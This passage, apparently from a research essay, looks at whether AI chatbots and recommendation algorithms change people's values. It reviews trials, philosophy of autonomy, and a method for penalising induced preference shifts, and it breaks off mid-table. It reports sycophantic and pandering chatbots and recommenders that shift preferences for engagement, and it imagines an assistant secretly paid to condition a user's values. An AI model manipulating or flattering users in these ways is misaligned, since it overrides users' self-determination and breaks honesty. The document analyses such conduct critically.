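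Slow change would be even harder to see. If the woman had 300 conversations that each slightly favoured her career, every one might look harmless. The researchers examined conversations separately, so they could not compare what she cared about in January with what she cared about in December. A transcript would not show whether she now treats her friends differently. Researchers could also see a change in values where there is none, since a woman who accepts the chatbot's judgment that her partner is selfish may have changed only her opinion of him.

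### What weeks of a different feed do

Social media companies used algorithms to arrange what people see long before chatbots existed, and researchers have tested the effects on real users. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced some users' algorithmic feeds on Facebook and Instagram with posts in chronological order. These users saw quite different political content and spent less time on the platforms, but the researchers detected no effect on their political attitudes or on polarisation. Reducing posts from like-minded sources on Facebook had no detectable effect on attitudes either.

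Two experiments on X have since found effects. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024; final version 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to rearrange the feeds of 1,256 Americans in the summer of 2024. They targeted posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices. After a week of seeing fewer such posts, people felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100. In a parallel experiment, people who saw more of them felt 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers compare each change to about three years of the long-term trend in American polarisation.

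Piccardi and colleagues also found that the hostile posts made people angrier and sadder while they were scrolling. In a survey the day after the experiment ended, the researchers found no significant difference in those emotions, but the difference in warmth was still there. They didn't measure again, so it is unclear how much longer that difference lasted.

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid 4,965 users to stay on either X's own algorithmic feed or its chronological one for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm moved views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. These users also became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans considered important, such as inflation, immigration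 and crime. Their party allegiance and their feelings about the other party did not change. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who were already using it.

The likely explanation is that the algorithm changed whom people followed. It showed them more posts by conservative activists, and some users began following those activists. Gauthier and colleagues worked out what these users would see in a chronological feed and found 60% more posts by conservative accounts than in the feeds of users who had never switched. Turning the algorithm off does not remove those accounts, which may be why Meta's users did not change either. Another possibility is that people who choose a chronological feed respond differently from those who accept the default.

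Both experiments on X changed attitudes, but neither showed a change in values. The ranking of policy issues comes closest, because it at least measures priorities. But someone who has read seven weeks of posts about crime may rank crime higher because she believes there is more of it, without caring any more about security than before.

The accounts people followed matter for the arithmetic because they let an effect persist in people's surroundings, not just in their minds. If the woman took the job while her priorities were briefly shifted, her new colleagues would keep talking about promotions every day, even if *r* was close to zero. Sharma and colleagues describe a similar compounding, in which people act on a distorted judgement and end up in circumstances that reflect it.

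### Weeks with a companion

Trials with companion chatbots come closest to the long exposure that the idea of human fine-tuning requires. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make five versions, ranging from one that was cold and formal to one that joked, claimed feelings and tried to build a relationship.

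People initially rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the difference was only 4 points. Attachment to the warmer versions grew, however. Their users were sadder than other users when conversations ended, and that sadness increased faster over the month. At the end, they were also more eager to seek AI companionship in future, by 5.8 points, and more inclined to believe that AI is conscious, by 4.9. Using the warmer versions for a month did not measurably improve their emotional or social health.

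Kirk and colleagues also ran a version of the trial in which 1,506 other people had just one conversation and answered the same questions a month later. In this group, the chatbot's warmth had no detectable effect on the wish for companionship or the belief in AI consciousness. The difference between the two versions is the best evidence so far that repeated use can have effects that a single conversation does not. Those effects were on a preference for one kind of company and a belief about machines, and the reported outcomes include no measure of how people rank their values.

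Other people are the main competing influence on a user, so it matters whether a chatbot displaces them. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans. Those in the AI groups discussed personal matters every other day with a chatbot that affirmed their views, stayed neutral or challenged them. Compared with the neutral group, people with the affirming chatbot became almost as inclined to seek advice from it as from friends and family. They were also a little less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale).

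They spent as much time with other people as the neutral group did, and they were no less willing to admit that they might be wrong. But in a shorter experiment by the same team, people who had just talked to an affirming chatbot felt less need to discuss their problem further. If the woman felt that way, her partner might never get to make his case.

Even if he did, he might find it hard to argue as well as a chatbot. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI systems moved people's political attitudes 4.6 percentage points more than elite competitive debaters did. The advantage came mostly from the AI writing more, with 294 words per reply compared with the debaters' 54. When the researchers held it to human length and speed, it did no better than coached debaters. But a partner can influence her in ways other than sending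 facts by text message, and nobody in these experiments heard from both sides over months.

Experiments also usually assign people a chatbot, while in everyday use people choose their own. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three styles, 54.6% chose the affirming one, mostly because they felt it understood them. Chatbots could therefore influence people more in everyday life than experiments with random assignment suggest. However, Conlon and Schwardmann's (2026) study of economic decisions, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found that people considered an especially sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary version. The results are compatible because the ordinary version already flattered its users, and people may want some validation without wanting as much as possible.

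Other trials have measured different outcomes. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) had people talk to the companion chatbot Replika for three weeks and looked at their social health and relationships. *Tailored to you* (2026) followed 992 people as they sought advice over five days, and found that chatbots with personal information about participants changed how those participants sought advice and shared information.

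The longest follow-up is an observational study, *Living with AI Companions* (2026). It surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to AI characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship predicted less contact with other people, which in turn predicted lower well-being. The users chose to use the app themselves, so loneliness may have led some of them to use it more. Almost two-thirds had also dropped out by the second survey. This study, too, measured well-being rather than values, so it can't show whether a year with an AI companion changes what people value.

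### Whether users become more alike

People's views might converge if hundreds of millions of them consult a few similar models, or move apart if each model agrees with whoever is using it. *AI Pandering* gives a reason to expect them to move apart. In its experiment, AI systems posed as users with various political outlooks, and the chatbots moved towards the user's initial view in 60% to 90% of conversations. But the experiment had no human users, so it could not show whether people's views change.

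Conlon and Schwardmann had 1,500 participants make ten decisions each, from a set of 30 that included investing money, sharing it with a stranger and supporting public policies. Participants first said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with a chatbot. The chatbot was sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for the participant's leaning than against it. Even so, chatbot users who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who decided without AI. Conlon and Schwardmann also surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom had expected the opposite.

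Choices seem to have converged mainly because the chatbot gave people information. They converged more when it stated more facts and gave a larger share of opposing arguments, and people's answers to questions with a correct answer became more accurate. People may also have discounted some of the chatbot's flattery. When the researchers made it even more sycophantic, choices converged less, but they did not move further apart than without AI.

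Conlon and Schwardmann found similar convergence in moral and subjective decisions, which makes the result relevant to values. But the result is about choices, which can converge while people's values still differ. Two people can give a stranger the same amount because they have learned the same facts about the situation, even though one cares about fairness and the other about looking generous. Each decision was also a single event, so the experiment could not show whether people would become more alike over years.

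Evidence from ordinary use is thinner. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) reviews research from several fields and argues that widespread use of the same models risks standardising how people write and reason. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) found that the range of concepts in WildChat conversations shrank around the release of new model versions. The paper treats this as partial support for its theory that people and models reinforce each other's beliefs. But new versions may also attract different users or tasks, which could explain the change, and a narrower range of concepts in chats does not by itself show that people's values have narrowed.

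People's values can also move in the same direction without becoming more alike. All three chatbots in Rahman and colleagues' study shifted people towards personal values. If everyone moved by the same 0.4 points, a society could become more self-interested while its members differed from one another as much as before, and a study that looked only for convergence would miss the change.

### The missing long-term data

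There appear to be no long-term data on whether using AI changes people's values. None of the trials of chatbots or feeds described here reports how participants ranked their values before and after weeks of use. Rahman and colleagues measured such rankings only within one session, and Teng and colleagues, who waited two weeks, did not measure them. *Talk2AI* (2026), a dataset of repeated persuasive conversations with AI, was created in response to a related criticism, that persuasion studies often measure attitudes only once, right after a single conversation.

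Researchers already have methods for detecting value change in everyday use. Velez and colleagues' experiment was large and long enough to detect a shift in an attitude of less than a tenth of a standard deviation. Researchers could run a similar experiment that measures values with Schwartz's questionnaire at the start, at the end and six months later. The Dutch and German panels that track people's values could also start asking about AI use. Heavy users probably differ from other people to begin with, so a panel would need measurements of their values from before they started using AI.

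Such measurements are becoming harder to get. ChatGPT alone had a billion weekly users by 2026, according to Conlon and Schwardmann, and people who have never used a chatbot are an increasingly unusual group to compare users with.

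## Judging whether a change in values is legitimate

Even a perfect long-term study could not show whether a change in someone's values was wrongful. Ruth and Owen, two invented people, both start out indifferent to farm animals. Ruth's friend stops eating meat, and Ruth asks a chatbot why anyone would do that. She argues with its answers for several weeks, reads a farmer's reply to the critics and spends a day at a pig farm. A year later she eats no meat, gives money to a wildlife charity and is bothered by how her neighbour treats his dog.

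Owen uses an AI assistant for recipes and news. A campaign group has secretly paid the company behind it to condition him. The assistant shows him meat dishes next to faintly disgusting pictures, praises him warmly when he cooks vegetables, and tells him touching stories about calves when he is in a good mood. After two years he eats no meat either, and he supports the same charity as Ruth.

Real conditioning is probably too weak to do this, but suppose it worked. Ruth and Owen would then give the same answers to a value questionnaire, and their scores would have moved by the same amount. Most people would still think Owen has grounds for complaint and Ruth does not. It is hard to explain the difference in a way that also helps with less obvious cases.

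### The value change problem

In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a 2023 workshop paper, Nora Ammann argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. She calls this the value change problem. Her argument has three premises: human values are malleable, only some changes in them are legitimate, and AI systems are increasingly able to affect how they change.

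Ammann supports the first premise by pointing out that nobody is born with a view on everything they will meet. Someone who faces a truly new situation has to form a view of it, which she counts as a change in values. That view need not have been latent all along. A child who hates violence, for example, might become a pacifist or come to believe that only a strong state can keep the peace. If both paths were open, the child's later values were not fixed in advance.

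Another objection is that only superficial values change. Perhaps a man who learns to love poetry has always valued pleasure and has found a new source of it. Ammann replies that one can invent a deeper, unchanging value to explain away any change, so the explanation is empty. The slow changes in the Dutch and German panels make it easier to accept the premise that values change. The premise about AI has the least direct evidence.

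Ammann uses "legitimate" to describe how a change came about, whatever its result. She takes the word from political philosophy, where a government can win power fairly and still govern badly. She has good reason to separate the process from the result, because a person has to judge the result using the values that changed.

Ammann's criterion is self-determination, which depends on how far the person directed the process and whether they could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. One of her examples is a man who is bored by jazz but suspects he is missing something, so he makes himself listen until he loves it. Another is a woman whose cult makes its members love jazz through drugs and psychological pressure. In a third, a recommendation algorithm shows someone one jazz video after another until they become obsessed with jazz. Ammann thinks this case is neither clearly legitimate nor clearly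 illegitimate.

Ruth meets the criterion easily, but Owen does not, because he cannot redirect a process he has never noticed. But some worthwhile changes are impossible to stop halfway. A gambler might check into a clinic that keeps his phone and bank cards for a month, because he expects to want them back after a week. Other changes happen without anyone directing them. A woman who becomes kinder after surviving a car crash did not direct that change, yet nobody has wronged her.

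Ammann offers the criterion as a starting point and names parenting and education as cases that still need work. She accepts that it would sometimes rule out changes many people would welcome. For example, it would forbid pressing a button that made everyone on Earth peaceful, unless each person could back out. But she thinks giving up on legitimacy would risk something much worse.

### Whether the value is the person's own

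Philosophers have long discussed similar cases as questions of autonomy, or self-government. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), most accounts require that a person be competent to reason and control herself, and that the desires she acts on be in some sense her own. Owen is competent, but it is harder to say whether his concern for animals is his own.

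Harry Frankfurt proposed an influential answer in 1971, based on the fact that people have desires about their desires. One addict may crave a drug and wish that the craving did not move him to act, while another has the same craving and is happy to follow it. For Frankfurt, a desire is fully a person's own when she wants it to be the one that moves her. His account works well for Franklin and colleagues' example of someone who notices a racist instinct in himself and wants to be rid of it.

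Frankfurt's test does not work for Owen. He is glad that he cares about animals, but his conditioning could have produced that gladness. The philosopher Taylor Cyr describes the general objection that a person brainwashed into approving of a terrible act would satisfy Frankfurt's conditions. Asking whether Owen approves of his own approval doesn't help, because the conditioning could have produced that too, and the same is true at every higher level.

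Other accounts require that a person's motives respond to reasons. If scientists proved that mussels feel nothing, Ruth would probably be willing to eat them. If Owen still felt sick at the sight of them, his aversion would not depend on the facts that could justify it. Checking whether a motive responds to such facts is a practical way to detect crude conditioning. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) points out, someone might manipulate a person's brain so skilfully that her endorsements responded very well to reasons. The requirement is also too strict in some cases. Othello is too jealous to take in the evidence that his wife is faithful, but killing her is still his own act.

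A related idea is that people should be able to question their motives in light of their other beliefs. Sharma and colleagues used something like it when they defined distorted value judgements in real chats. Their definition includes cases where the AI gives a confident moral verdict and the user adopts it uncritically. That seems a sensible warning sign, but people also accept a trusted friend's word that they have behaved badly, sometimes without much thought, and they are often right to do so.

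### How the value came about

All these tests are based on the person's state of mind, and Alfred Mele uses a thought experiment to show why this may not be enough. Ann is a philosopher who works extremely hard because she has come to value her work over many years. Beth is equally gifted but more relaxed, until their dean hires brainwashers who secretly give her Ann's values. Afterwards, Beth's mind is like Ann's in every relevant way. A test based only on their present states must give the same result for both, so a test that distinguishes them has to include their history.

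John Christman proposed a test for whether a desire is autonomous, which Mele quotes and discusses in *History and Personal Autonomy* (1993). A desire is autonomous if the person paid attention to its development and did not resist, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention. Her lack of resistance must not be due to anything that inhibits self-reflection, and her reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception. In his reply, *Defending Historical Autonomy* (1993), Christman says he hopes to extend the model from desires to values and character traits.

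Owen fails this test, since he would surely have objected to the disgusting pictures if he had noticed what they were for. But a generous man who, as a boy, fought every attempt to teach him to share also fails it, even though his generosity still seems to be his. The condition about self-reflection is also a problem, because applying it requires knowing which influences inhibit a person's reflection and which merely inform it, and that is very close to the original question.

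Mikhail Valdman holds that a desire's origin does not affect whether it is autonomous. On his view, a desire is autonomous if and only if the person has deliberately decided that it is worth keeping and acting on. *Autonomy and History* objects that theories requiring a proper origin and theories requiring a deliberate decision both demand too much, because many autonomous desires lack one or both. A woman's love for the town where she grew up might be an example, as she may never have decided to keep it.

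Valdman's view is still useful because it brings out two questions that a judge has to decide separately, whether the person was wronged and whether the value is now theirs. If Owen found out about the conditioning, thought hard about animals and decided to go on caring, the value might become his own, but he could still complain about what the company did to him. Similarly, someone whose parents tricked her into studying medicine may come to love being a doctor and still resent the trick.

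### Adapting to what is available

In Aesop's fable, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Jon Elster used the story in 1983 to describe adaptive preferences, in which people stop wanting something because they cannot have it, but don't notice that this is the reason. He contrasted this with deliberately training oneself to want what is possible. Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum drew the political lesson that poor or oppressed people's contentment is weak evidence that others treat them well.

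*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) treats such adaptation as a problem for any AI that simply serves what people want. Someone who learns a fact ends up with better-informed preferences, but someone who adapts to an oppressive or addictive environment does not. For example, a lonely man who talks to a companion chatbot every evening may come to think that friends are overrated. One way to find out whether this is sour grapes is to restore the option. If a colleague invites him to dinner and he is delighted, he had not stopped wanting company.

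But adaptation can also be healthy. A runner who loses a leg may gradually stop caring about marathons and become absorbed in chess. If a surgeon could restore the leg, she might want to run again, but that would not make her interest in chess a delusion. This standard also doesn't apply to Owen, because nobody took meat away from him.

### Openness and consent

The influence on Owen was hidden, and perhaps that is what matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that experts often define manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without that person's full awareness or understanding. They contrast it with rational persuasion, which uses honest and rational arguments so that people authentically endorse their new beliefs. The report adds that researchers disagree about where one ends and the other begins. One reason is that "authentically" brings back the problem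 of what makes a value someone's own.

Hidden influence can be harmless. For example, a teacher may choose games that reward fairness without telling her pupils why. Influence can also be objectionable when it is open, as it would be if a cult told recruits in advance that it would keep them tired and away from their families until they believed. Disclosure also does not always give people much control, as the failed warnings about biased autocomplete suggest.

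Franklin and colleagues suggest asking what preferences people want to have (their meta-preferences) and how they want those preferences to come about (their preference-change preferences). Someone may wish she cared more about animals but still refuse to be hypnotised into it. They cite the philosopher Ben Colburn, who argues that unconscious preference change interferes with autonomy because people then cannot correctly understand why they want what they want. On this account, learning and deliberate work on one's own character are acceptable, while manipulation and induced addiction are not.

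This is probably the most useful standard for judging an AI system, because a developer can ask people in advance. Owen would have said no. It also allows for differences between people, so a gambler can ask for stricter treatment than his neighbour would accept.

But it has a serious counterexample. A man brought up to believe that doubt is sinful may want no argument ever to change his values. If his wishes determined which changes were legitimate, it would be wrong to change his values through an honest conversation like Ruth's, yet there would be no grounds to criticize the upbringing that closed his mind. An AI could also first make people comfortable with being influenced, and then influence them with their consent.

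One might instead ask what people would want if they were fully informed and calm, with plenty of time to reflect. Franklin and colleagues reply that these requirements are themselves meta-preferences. Some people think their true preferences emerge in their more emotional moments, and would not want a calmer version of themselves to overrule those preferences. Franklin and colleagues also warn against letting a weak meta-preference automatically override a strong ordinary preference.

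### The earlier self and the later self

We have to apply each standard from some point in time, and the person's answer may depend on which point we choose. Owen would have rejected his present way of life before the conditioning, but he would now reject his old one.

Derek Parfit illustrated the conflict in 1984 with a young nineteenth-century Russian nobleman who will one day inherit large estates. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he expects to grow more conservative with age. He therefore signs a document giving the land away, which only his wife can revoke, and makes her promise never to do so, even if he asks. In middle age, he asks her to revoke it. Parfit thinks she might reasonably feel that she is bound by her promise to the young man and that the older one can't release her. Many people would instead feel that she owes more to the man her husband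 is now.

When someone else is about to change a person, his earlier self has an obvious claim, because only that self exists to give or refuse consent. L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) explains why that consent can never be fully informed. Some experiences, such as having a child, teach people things they could not have learned otherwise and change what they care about. Someone deciding whether to become a parent therefore cannot work out how much she will value it, however many parents she consults. Paul suggests she may have to decide whether she wants to discover who she would become. Ruth's day at the pig farm was a milder case, and she could hardly have gone if legitimacy required her to know beforehand how it would affect her.

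Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) proposes that people making such decisions should give weight to the values of their past, present and future selves. Suppose Owen's earlier self would score a life with meat at 8 and a life without it at 3, while his later self would score them at 2 and 9. If *w* is the weight on the later self, the life in which he changes is worth

3(1 − *w*) + 9*w* = 3 + 6*w*.

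With equal weights, that comes to 6. The value of the life in which he does not change depends on whose opinion counts. If only the selves who would exist in that life count, he scores it at 8 throughout, and it is better not to change. If the opinion of the animal lover, who would never exist in that life, also counts, its value is 8(1 − *w*) + 2*w*, or 5 with equal weights, and it is better to change.

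The calculation also assumes that a point means the same to both selves, as adding up Bob's scores did in the conspiracy example. The main problem here, though, is that Ruth's numbers could be identical to Owen's. Although weighing up the selves can help someone choose a life for herself, it leaves out how people changed, so it cannot explain why one person has a complaint and the other does not.

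Christine Korsgaard argues that the practical need to act as a unit over time helps to make someone one person rather than a series of separate selves. If she is right, which self's values prevail matters less than whether the person's own actions led her from the old values to the new ones. Ruth's did, because she followed up a suspicion that she was missing something. Agnes Callard calls this aspiration, which means acting on a partial grasp of a value in order to grasp it fully. Owen's old and new values have no such link. That seems to be the best explanation of why the two cases differ. But the lack of a link would also count against the survivor of the car crash, so it is grounds for complaint only when someone else has caused it.

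### Why later approval does not settle the matter

It is tempting to ask people afterwards whether they are happy with how they have changed. Kanwal and Tran include a test of this kind in their proposal for governing AI influence, which they call reflective endorsement. In the notation used earlier for training objectives, they require that

*D*(τ; θ*T*) ≤ ε,

where τ is the whole course of events, θ*T* is the person's state at the end, and *D* is how dissatisfied she would then be with what happened. The developer chooses the limit ε.

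This condition is valuable because it can detect influence that people come to regret. But like the final reward objective, it favours thorough conditioning, which could leave Owen with no dissatisfaction. Kanwal and Tran also want limits on manipulation, and in Owen's case any objection would have to rest on those limits alone.

A person's approval of a change in their values is evidence that the change was legitimate only if they would have been less likely to approve of an illegitimate one. If nine in ten people approve after an honest argument and nine in ten approve after successful conditioning, a person's approval does not indicate which took place. If conditioning produced more approval than argument, approval would count slightly against legitimacy. Regret does not have this problem, because an influence designed to win approval does not tend to produce regret.

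Later approval can become informative again. Someone could tell Owen exactly what the assistant did, stop the conditioning for several months and let him hear from people who disagree. If he still cared about animals after that, his approval would depend much less on the original influence. His approval would then be good evidence that the value was now his own, though not that the company had been entitled to give it to him. Developers could also describe a method of influence to people who have never experienced it and ask whether they would accept it, since the method could not have shaped their answers.

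### What metaethics changes

The argument so far has not addressed whether it is correct to care about animals. Philosophers disagree about what would make a value correct, and their answers affect what they can say about Ruth and Owen.

A moral realist thinks there are moral truths that do not depend on what anyone thinks. If animal suffering matters, Ruth and Owen both now see something they used to miss, and a realist can call both changes improvements. The realist can still object to Owen's treatment. His new view is right only by luck, because the same pictures and praise could have taught him to despise animals, and people can have a right not to be conditioned, even into believing the truth. But realism makes it easier to argue that a good result outweighs a bad method. That is dangerous in practice, since a developer who felt sure of the moral truth might feel justified in shaping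 the values of millions of people.

Constructivists hold that the correct values are those people would reach through the right procedure of reasoning, so there is no separate truth for the procedure to discover. Ruth's change has a better claim to be an improvement because she reached it by reasoning. Owen's would be an improvement only if he could have reached the same view properly. Constructivists can still judge that some values people endorse are mistaken. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Korsgaard holds that people have many practical identities, such as parent or citizen, and that the most general is a moral identity that gives everyone the same basic duties. On her view, someone whom an AI led to despise strangers would be mistaken. The weakness of constructivism is that philosophers disagree about which procedure is right, and different procedures may favour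 different values.

Subjectivists hold that values depend on people's attitudes and that there is no further standard. They can compare Owen's values with his earlier ones, with Ruth's or with their own, but cannot say that any of these is correct independently of everyone's attitudes. They can still condemn secretly conditioning someone, on the grounds that most people hate the idea of it happening to them. The view is harder to defend when the influence is universal. If an AI changed everyone's values and left everyone satisfied, nobody would object afterwards, and a subjectivist could condemn that future only by the standards people have today.

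Realists, constructivists and subjectivists could all condemn Owen's treatment, so a judge can decide his case without settling this debate. The debate matters more for Ammann's button that makes everyone peaceful. A realist might be tempted to press the button, while a constructivist would want to know whether people could have reasoned their way to peace.

### The objection that people change one another all the time

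Parents, teachers, friends and advertisers all shape people's values, often without asking. Kanwal and Tran trace deliberate attempts to do this back to Aristotle, who thought moral education should train desire through habit. They also cite feminist and anti-racist writers who argue that unequal power has already shaped what people want from work or family life. If such influence is normal, singling out AI may seem odd.

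The objection refutes the view that every change in values caused by an AI is wrongful, since Ruth's chatbot influenced her as a well-read friend might have. But the objection does not show that all AI influence is acceptable. People already condemn some human influence, including that of cults and war propaganda, and AI raises the same concerns in a different combination.

Scale is one difference. A teacher with strong views reaches a few hundred pupils, who also have other teachers, while a chatbot with a billion users can repeat the same leaning in every conversation. Kanwal and Tran point to a Facebook experiment in which changing the feeds of 689,003 people altered how much emotion they expressed, though only by a tiny amount. Scale makes mistakes do more harm and leaves fewer people outside the influence who could notice them. It does not make an influence wrongful by itself, since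 a best-selling novelist can legitimately influence a great many readers.

Another difference is how much each side knows about the other. Owen's assistant has two years of his messages, while he knows nothing about its instructions. Therapists also know far more about their patients than patients know about them, but professional rules limit how they may use that knowledge. It is uncertain how much the imbalance helps an AI, since personal information made the chatbots only slightly more persuasive in Hackenburg and colleagues' political experiments.

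Purpose matters too, but it is harder to judge. A friend usually wants what is good for the person, while a company also wants revenue. Franklin and colleagues mention Richard Thaler's term "sludge" for techniques that serve their designers at the expense of the people they influence. But mixed motives alone do not make an influence illegitimate, since teachers earn salaries and still care about their pupils. Some influences have no purpose, as when a chatbot picks up a leaning from the example answers it was trained on. The company is still responsible for what it does after it learns of the leaning.

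Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that developers should align AI systems with standards suited to their social roles, such as the ideal of a good assistant, instead of with individual preferences. Parents may try to make a child kinder, but an accountant who tried to do the same to a client would be overstepping. Owen asked for recipes and news, which gave the assistant no authority to educate him morally. Ruth's chatbot was answering a moral question, so it had more freedom to discuss morality.

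### The opposite worry: keeping people as they are

An AI system may also do wrong by keeping someone's values from changing, so Owen's case doesn't show that AI systems should always leave people's values alone. Suppose Ruth's assistant had learned that she loved steak and tried to serve that preference. It left her friend's article about farming out of her news, suggested steakhouses at weekends and answered her question about vegetarians with a joke. Ruth would still be indifferent to animals and pleased with her assistant. She would never learn that she had missed anything, so she would be even less likely than Owen to complain.

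Ammann argues that preventing people's values from changing can wrong them too. A society that stopped its members from exploring new ways of life would be authoritarian, even if it never told them what to believe. She also adapts an argument from John Stuart Mill. People have often been wrong about what is right or valuable, so while they act on their best current view, they should protect their ability to revise it. For example, an assistant that had preserved its users' values in 1750 would have preserved a widespread acceptance of slavery.

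Value lock-in occurs when people can no longer revise their values at all. It can happen gradually, without anyone forbidding change, through what Ammann, following the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, calls value collapse. What people value guides what they notice. When they state a value explicitly, especially as a number, they distinguish more sharply between what deserves attention and what doesn't. A school that measures learning by grades will notice grades, and may gradually stop noticing curiosity or wisdom. Because nobody is looking for what the number leaves out, the school doesn't discover that it was a poor summary of learning.

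AI could make this worse by pursuing explicit goals more effectively and in more parts of life. In one of Ammann's examples, a company uses AI to sort job applications. A human reader might notice an unusual candidate and realise that the company needs someone it had never thought to ask for. An AI that scores applications against the existing criteria is better at finding people who fit them and at passing over everyone else. The company's idea of a good employee would then stop developing. Similarly, an assistant that chose someone's hobbies to suit her known tastes might never suggest a hobby that would have changed her.

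Ammann supports this with examples rather than measurements, so it is unclear how common or severe the problem is. She also accepts that numbers are useful and that people might find ways to state their values explicitly without losing the ability to correct them. The worry is still plausible enough to take as seriously as manipulation, particularly because many assistants are meant to serve known preferences.

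One objection is that some values should be hard to change. Constitutions protect basic rights from passing majorities, and a recovering alcoholic may want his assistant to remind him that he decided to stay sober. One of Ammann's critics goes further and argues that people would not want their most basic values to change at all, only the values that serve as means to them. But people often cannot tell which of their values are basic. A slaveholder in 1750 might have counted the natural order of society among his basic values. A value can also be hard to change without being impossible to change, since most constitutions allow amendments and the alcoholic can dismiss his assistant.

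Protecting people from one danger can expose them to the other. If a company stopped its chatbot from discussing the ethics of meat, no one could use it to treat users as Owen's assistant treated him, but the chatbot would also be useless to Ruth. Kanwal and Tran similarly criticise the unanimity rule ParetoUD because it so often permits only inaction. They also consider neutrality an unrealistic goal for systems that inevitably shape their users.

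Secret conditioning is usually a clearer wrong than lock-in when it is done to a single person, because she would have refused it. Lock-in is probably more serious for a whole society, since it removes the means of correcting every other mistake, including past manipulation. The worst case would combine the two. If Owen's assistant had also taught him to distrust anyone who defended farming, he would have lost the ability to reconsider the value he had acquired.

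### Questions for a particular case

Every standard above has a counterexample, so none works as a definition. They are still useful as evidence, just as several imperfect tests can help a doctor make a diagnosis. The table restates them as questions and applies them to Ruth, in the original version of her story, and to Owen.

| Question | Ruth | Owen |
|---|---|---|
| Would the person have accepted this kind of influence beforehand? | Yes. She asked the question and chose to visit the farm. | Almost certainly not. |
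| Could they find out what was influencing them, and on whose behalf? | Mostly, though she knew little about how the company had trained the chatbot. | No. The company hid both. |
| Could they stop or change direction at a reasonable cost? | Yes, at any point. | Only by accident, for instance by changing assistants. |
| Did the influence work through reasons and experiences they could assess? | Yes. | Barely. The stories about calves may have contained some true information. |
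| Was it within the role they had given the AI? | Yes. | No. He wanted recipes and news. |
| Did they go on hearing other views? | Yes, including a farmer's. | Perhaps from friends, but not from the assistant. |
| Do they still approve after learning how it happened and spending time away from the influence? | Probably. | Nobody has asked him. |
| Can they still change their minds? | Yes. | Probably, if the aversion fades or he learns to discount it. |

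A judge should give the first three answers the most weight when deciding whether someone has wronged the person, rather than simply count them all. Owen's case fails all three. His later approval could not cancel that, but it would matter for what should happen next. The company should tell him what it did, stop doing it and leave the rest to him. It should not try to restore his old values by secretly conditioning him to enjoy meat again, because that would repeat the method that took them away.

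Ruth's case would be less clear if her chatbot had a slight leaning, unknown to her and the company, that made it describe animals' suffering more vividly than farmers' difficulties. She could not have discovered this by talking to it. But she argued with its answers, read the farmer's reply and saw the pigs for herself, so the leaning was only one of several influences she could check against one another. If she had relied on the chatbot alone, it would be much harder to say whether the change was legitimate, even though nobody had meant to change her.

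## Limiting unwanted influence on values

A rule against secretly conditioning people, as Owen's assistant did, would be easy to write. Unplanned influence is harder to limit, because someone first has to estimate how users would have developed without it. Developers can use such an estimate in training or in tests before release. Lawmakers can ban some methods, and users can take a few precautions.

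### Penalising change during training

An AI with a short horizon can still be rewarded for clickbait, and the unanimity rule ParetoUD often allows an AI only to do nothing. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tried a compromise in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. Their recommendation algorithm may plan ahead, but it scores badly if users like its recommendations only because it has changed their preferences.

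The method needs an estimate of what users would otherwise have come to want. The researchers train a network on records of what past users saw and chose. From a user's history, the network estimates her current preferences, and a fixed formula turns these into the probability that she will choose each item on the next list. Training adjusts the network until its predictions fit the choices in the records. To estimate how a new recommender would affect her preferences, a program takes a list from that recommender, simulates her choice, adds it to her history and repeats. It can do the same with a recommender the developer considers safe.

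The researchers used two standards of comparison, the user's initial preferences and the preferences she would develop if recommendations were random. They treated random recommendations as an approximation to having no recommender.

In the simulation, preferences and items are directions on a circle. If both have length 1, an item's score is the cosine of the angle between them, so a perfect match scores 1 and an opposite scores −1. Suppose a recommender shifts a user's taste from 130° to 270° and then shows her items at 270°. Each item scores 1 by her current preferences but −0.77 by her initial ones. If the two scores count equally, they add up to 0.23 per item, compared with 2 if the recommender had left her taste alone and matched it. The penalised recommenders were scored this way, with a third, equally weighted score based on the user's preferences under random recommendations.

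The simulated users all started near 130°. Their choices became more predictable around 80° and especially around 270°, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving them toward those angles. The table gives average total scores over 1,000 simulated runs.

| Recommender | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By preferences under random recommendations | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
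| One step ahead, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| One step ahead, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
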